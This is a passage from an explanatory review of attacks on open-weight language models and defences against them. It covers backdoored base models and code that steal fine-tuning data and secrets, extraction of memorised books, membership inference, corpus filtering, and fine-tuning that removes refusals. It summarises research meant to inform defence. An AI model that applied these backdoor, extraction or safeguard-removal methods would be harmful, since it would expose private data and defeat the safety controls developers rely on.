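Longer fine-tuning made the theft easier because the model memorised the private queries better. The attack also worked when the victim used LoRA, stored the weights at lower precision or added safety examples to the training data.

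The most promising countermeasure is to leave the queries out of the loss, so that training rewards the model only for predicting answers. This reduced the average match between the output and a real query from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for a model without a backdoor that did train on the queries. Zhang and colleagues present this result as evidence of why the attack works, and conclude elsewhere that no defence they tried was satisfactory. They don't report whether leaving out the queries makes the model less useful. The model still learns the answers, and they didn't test whether another backdoor could extract those.

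### Training with noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished model, whatever method they use. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let M be a training procedure that involves chance. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

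and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose that an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's letter was in the data. If we ignore δ, a budget of ε = 1 means that the finished model can raise this to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all.

The standard method, DP-SGD, shrinks each example's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise before every update. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it stopped the theft almost completely but ruined the model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems:

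| Training | Average match with a real query | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Without noise** | 50.9% | 14.0% |
| **ε = 100** | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| **ε = 8** | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| **ε = 4** | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Training with noise also took about one and a half times as much time and memory. Even at ε = 100, where the formula gives no useful guarantee, the attacker recovered very little. Results like this have encouraged developers to choose large privacy budgets, assuming that the formula overestimates the risk. The formula covers a worst case in which one example changes a particular weight at every opportunity, no other example touches that weight, and the attacker sees every update.

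Feng and Tramèr showed that an upstream developer can cause almost exactly this worst case. They prepared image models in which one chosen example strongly activates a neuron that no other example activates. Since the gradient has a maximum size, nearly all of it goes to that neuron's weights. The attacker then queries the finished model with the chosen example and compares the output with the original model's. This reveals nearly as much as the formula allows, although the attacker never sees the individual updates.

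The attack doesn't break the differential privacy guarantee. The attacker learns only whether one example, which they must already have, was in the training data. Feng and Tramèr also simplified the problem by assuming that the victim retrains only the last layers. Still, if a patient's presence in a dataset would reveal a diagnosis, a developer who doesn't trust the original model should choose a small ε and accept the loss of accuracy.

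### Adapters and supplied code in 2026

Feng and Tramèr left two common training practices for later work to address. Many developers train only an adapter, such as the add-on in LoRA, and most use the Adam optimiser, which bases each update partly on earlier gradients and so mixes examples together. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with an adapter in which each training example gets its own neuron and each neuron updates at most once, so there are no earlier gradients to mix in.

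They recovered 59% to 79% of the training examples, with the meaning largely intact, from models that included GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Their attacker runs the server in federated learning, so it supplies the adapter and automatically receives the participants' combined updates. The attacker also needs public data that resembles the private data. An attacker who had only published a model would still have to obtain the trained adapter.

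In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tampered with the program code supplied with a model, rather than with its weights, to steal passwords, access keys and similar strings. These strings look random and may occur only once in the training data. While the victim trains the model, the hidden code looks for them and makes the model memorise them in a form that the attacker can later request. The victim's computers can be offline throughout training, because the attacker gets the secrets from the model after the victim puts it into service.

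The researchers added invented secrets to public datasets, and the attack recovered over 98% of them exactly on each of three tasks. When the share of secrets in the text rose from 0.37% to 0.68%, the rate for the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 67%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of the secrets, but they had designed it for ordinary questions, which often start with the same few words.

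Four code scanners and 30 reviews by AI models all failed to flag the attacker's code. DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced the theft to zero but removed more than half of what the model gained from fine-tuning on the main task. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker's code could also switch off the noise that DP-SGD adds. A developer can avoid this attack by refusing to run code supplied with a model, although nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require such code. Removing passwords and keys from the data before training helps whatever the attacker does to the model.

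### Getting back to the fine-tuned model

An attacker who never regains access to the model gets nothing. The four attacks differ in the access they need and in what the victim has to do first:

| Attack | Access after fine-tuning | What the victim must do | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feng and Tramèr** | The weights | Retrain the whole model as a classifier | Dozens of examples |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | Text queries | Include the queries in the loss | Up to 76.3% of queries in the realistic setting |
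| **Shi and colleagues** | The participants' combined updates | Train the server's adapter | 59% to 79% of examples |
| **Li and colleagues** | Text queries | Run the supplied code | Over 98% of planted secrets |

A hospital that uses its model only internally is therefore much safer than a company that offers a public chatbot. The operator of a public chatbot still has some chance of noticing the attack, because in Zhang and colleagues' realistic setting it takes 100,000 nearly identical requests (2,000 answers for each of 50 first words). None of the researchers tested whether limiting the number of requests would stop the theft, and a patient attacker could spread them over many accounts.

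The attacker also has to find out who used the model. Developers often name the model they started from. To identify those who don't, Zhang and colleagues added a second backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a meaningless question. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model gave this reply 99% of the time and the Llama model 81%, while models without the backdoor never did.

*Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers publish checksums (hashes of the model files) and that users insist on them. As with other backdoors, checksums don't help if the original developer is dishonest. Discarding a backdoored model stops further theft, but the attacker keeps any data already copied.

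## A downstream developer who downloads the weights

Someone who downloads an open model can attack the people whose text went into the training data and the developer who set limits on what the model would do. Unlike an upstream developer, who can prepare a model in advance to steal fine-tuning data, a downloader has to work with whatever honest training left in the weights. But the downloader has unlimited time and can work without being monitored.

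### Text that a model has memorised

A model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out, so it can give an attacker something they have never seen, such as a stranger's phone number. Membership inference only shows whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data, but that can still reveal a person's diagnosis.

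Wang and colleagues describe an early case in which researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with certain openings and got back email addresses and phone numbers. Nasr and colleagues (2023) later extracted training data from closed models, which outsiders can only query. An attacker therefore doesn't need the weights to extract training data, but having them makes it much easier to find out what a model has memorised.

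The usual test takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the beginning and checks whether it continues with the exact ending. This gives a yes or a no, although most deployed models choose each token partly at random and may answer differently next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the probability of the exact ending instead:

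p = Π p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), multiplied over every token x_t of the ending.

Suppose the ending has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%. Then the probability p of generating the exact ending is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it would appear about once in 200 attempts. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model had a p of 35.2%, so an attacker would need fewer than three attempts on average. Someone with the weights can compute p in a single pass through the text, without generating anything.

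Cooper and colleagues counted an ending as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. To check that a model couldn't reach this threshold by luck, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached it. In one of the books, a novel, p for every other ending was more than a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

### Some books almost whole, most hardly at all

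They then tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have trained on. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, and used the first half of each passage as the prompt. The table gives the share of a book's characters that fell within at least one second half that the model would generate with a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

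| Model | Book | p of 1% or more | p of 10% or more | p of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | The first *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| **Llama 1 65B** | The first *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| **Llama 1 65B** | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| **Pythia 12B** | The first *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
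| **Pythia 12B** | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but that average doesn't show the exceptions.

Larger models generally memorised more, but size doesn't explain all the differences. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 3.9% and 5.8%. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of similar size, although Meta had trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' training choices, such as whether to remove duplicates.

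The test behind these percentages supplies half of the text as prompts, so they don't mean that an attacker could obtain a book this way. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover a whole book by giving Llama 3.1 70B a fragment of the first line of *Harry Potter* and letting it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They had to insert the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

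Cooper and colleagues stress that this is an extreme case and there are easier ways to pirate a book. The legal consequences could matter more. They argue that a model may itself count as a copy of a book it has memorised, so every download would distribute the book again. Damages in the United States can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the model destroyed. The American courts that had considered this argument by then were not receptive to it.

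The book results are only a rough guide for private text. Popular books and their best-known passages appear in many places on the web, whereas a private letter may appear once, so a model is less likely to have memorised it. But the tests also underestimate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. An attacker who already has most of a document may therefore be able to recover the rest.

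### Guessing whether a text was in the corpus

Membership inference is harder for large language models than the book results might suggest. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

The attacker first trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text. About half of the reference models have therefore trained on any given document, and the others haven't. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the document and calculates

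Λ = p(loss | trained on the document) / p(loss | not trained on it),

using the reference models to estimate both probabilities. A Λ well above 1 suggests that the document was in the training data, and a Λ of 1 tells the attacker nothing.

Hayes and colleagues measured success by the chance that the attack gives a document from the training data a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. They used 128 reference models for each attack. When they trained the target in the usual way, with a single pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, the results for seven model sizes ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models weren't consistently easier to attack. Repeating the training data made the attack more successful, raising the result for one model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

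Some earlier studies had reported scores of about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less computation. But the studies' examples from outside the corpus were written after the model was trained, so an attack could score well just by recognising newer text. In controlled tests, these attacks often did little better than guessing.

The attack was unreliable even for the documents it most strongly identified as training data. Of the top 1,000, 713 had been used in training. An author who wants to prove that a developer used their work would need better evidence. The secret planted in *Winter Soldier* provides it, but only for owners who prepared their dataset before releasing it.

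Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 documents. The easiest had about a one in 100,000 chance of being extracted on each attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. A model can evidently respond slightly differently to a document it has trained on without being able to repeat it. This doesn't contradict the results for *Harry Potter*, because Llama 3.1 70B has 500 times as many parameters as the model in this test and trained on a book that people quote all over the web.

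The attack would also be expensive for a downloader. To use it on a model with 70 billion parameters, they would need to train many comparable reference models.

### What the weights add, and what cleaning removes

A company that sells access to a closed model can limit the number of queries, block answers that repeat training text and watch for suspicious customers. A company can do none of this once people run its model on their own computers. Someone who has the weights can also read exact probabilities, as Cooper and colleagues did, instead of estimating them from thousands of answers.

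In their 2026 review, Zingg and colleagues conclude that membership inference attacks are only marginally stronger against open-weight models than against closed ones. They also report that the attacks are generally weak against pre-trained models but stronger against fine-tuned ones. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters and publishes it therefore creates a greater risk of membership inference than a developer who publishes a model trained only on web pages.

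Developers can clean the corpus before training, but each method leaves gaps. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a particular text, but a filter that removes duplicate pages would keep different pages that quote the same passage. Cooper and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete passages from the Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, probably because many websites quote them.

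Programs that remove names, addresses and other personal details protect both a published corpus and the model trained on it. According to Zingg and colleagues, these programs miss some details and delete useful text, and a model can sometimes infer sensitive facts from text that seems harmless. Developers can also change the training objective so that the model repeats less text word for word, but it will still repeat some. If someone discovers a leak after release, the developer can publish a filter for it but can't make anyone use it.

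### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the corpus

Fine-tuning can undo safety training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Safety training usually teaches a model not to use certain knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so a downloader who fine-tunes the model only has to make the knowledge available again.

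In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They removed documents on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured related but harmless knowledge with a public multiple-choice test to avoid working with dangerous material.

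The filter has two stages. The first searches for words from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of pre-training documents contain too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest and flags which to remove, so that an ordinary biology lesson can stay. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

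The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the word list flags. This deleted 8.42% of the pre-training documents, many of them presumably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, but acknowledged that standard benchmarks might miss other effects.

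The original test of the filtered models' knowledge had four options per question, so guessing should get 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer would get 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

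They then tested whether a downloader could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics for 10,000 steps. The models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. The two defences have different weaknesses:

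| What the downloader does | Filtered corpus | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tunes on text about the missing topics** | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| **Fine-tunes on unrelated Wikipedia text** | Knowledge stays missing | Quickly stops working |
| **Puts a passage with the answer in the prompt** | Fails | Resists |
| **Fine-tunes and puts the passage in the prompt** | Fails | Fails |

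The second row matters because many honest users fine-tune a model on their own documents. They could remove circuit breaking without meaning to, but they can't teach a filtered model facts that their documents don't contain.

### How much protection ignorance gives

Ten thousand steps of retraining is a large improvement on a few hundred, but it is still a small obstacle. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

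O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. The public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless substitutes. Text with real instructions for a weapon might be much harder to assemble. But the researchers didn't test how good the data has to be, so the cost of an attack is unknown.

The third row of the table shows a more basic limit of filtering, which removes facts but not the ability to read. A model that never saw an answer in training can still find it in a passage. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when they could see the abstract. An agent with web search could find such passages by itself, but then the user could also have found the information without the model, which limits how much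 the model adds.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for approved researchers. A developer who releases the weights can't control access in this way.

Combining the two defences protected the models against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning together with a passage in the prompt.

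Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from their training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on specific facts and can develop from many kinds of text.

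They also tried poisoning their own corpus by having another language model rewrite biology texts with errors and adding the results to the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the models' scores on the test. This may be because the errors varied from text to text and didn't add up to a consistent false belief.

The experiments used fairly small models without post-training and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has lost a dangerous ability. An attack that O'Brien and colleagues didn't try might also have worked better.

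### OpenAI attacks its own model before release

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could do with the larger one, which has about 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker can collect specialised data and retrain the model extensively, but can't build a comparable one from scratch.

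They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving them access to web search, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

The retrained biology model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

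In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference. The original model had never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the improvement could be due to chance. In a harder test that simulated whole computer networks, no version succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general problems such as poor time management, which training on hacking challenges did little to fix.

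OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached the "High" level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the original model. Developers of stronger open models can't rely on these results because they describe only one model in August 2025.

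Wallace and colleagues also provide some evidence about filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the text had little visible effect. O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document, which may be why their models lost so much more. The comparison between the two studies is loose because they used different models, filters and tests.

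Despite the phrase "worst case" in the title, no such test can establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had little specialised data and used simple software tools around the model. They also didn't try restoring the filtered-out documents through further pre-training, as a determined attacker might. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, although OpenAI's training methods were probably better than most attackers'.

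A second difficulty is that if every developer compares a new model only with the latest ones, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models could already do, and found that on most biology tests another open model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues raise the problem of gradual steps themselves and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

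Later guidance calls for other developers to run similar tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also says developers should consider other changes a downloader could make, such as editing the weights, merging models or storing the weights at lower precision. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing a model's performance after adversarial fine-tuning.

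### What auditors gain from the same access

The access that helps an attacker also helps people who want to check a model. Cooper and colleagues needed the weights to compute exact probabilities, so an author can learn far more about how much of their book Llama has memorised than about how much a closed model has. Anyone running an open model can repeat the developer's benchmarks on the exact version they use, whereas a company that sells access can quietly switch models. Zingg and colleagues add that much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models comes from work on open ones.

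Publishing the training data has different effects from publishing the weights. People can search an open corpus for their own name or writing, which is far more reliable than membership inference. Strangers can search it too, so an attacker doesn't need to extract the data from the model. Open data also makes it easier for copyright holders to sue, and Zingg and colleagues report that developers have become less willing to publish it.

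With ordinary software, openness helps defenders because when someone finds a flaw, users install the fix. Zingg and colleagues argue that this works poorly for language models, because there is no cheap and reliable way to fix a model and an attacker who wants dangerous answers can keep using the old version. The people at risk may never have used the model, so they can't protect themselves by updating it. Zingg and colleagues therefore judge that open weights currently favour the attacker when the danger is misuse.

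That judgement matters most for models with dangerous abilities. An attacker gains little from the weights of a weaker model, while auditors and honest users still benefit. Fine-tuning can't raise a model's abilities without limit, so tests before release can help distinguish the two cases.

Developers can also choose which parts to publish. They could let selected auditors examine a closed model under a confidentiality agreement, though fewer people would then check it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and their filter's code but withheld the documents the filter removed. Other researchers can therefore study how well the filter works, while an attacker has to collect the missing text themselves.
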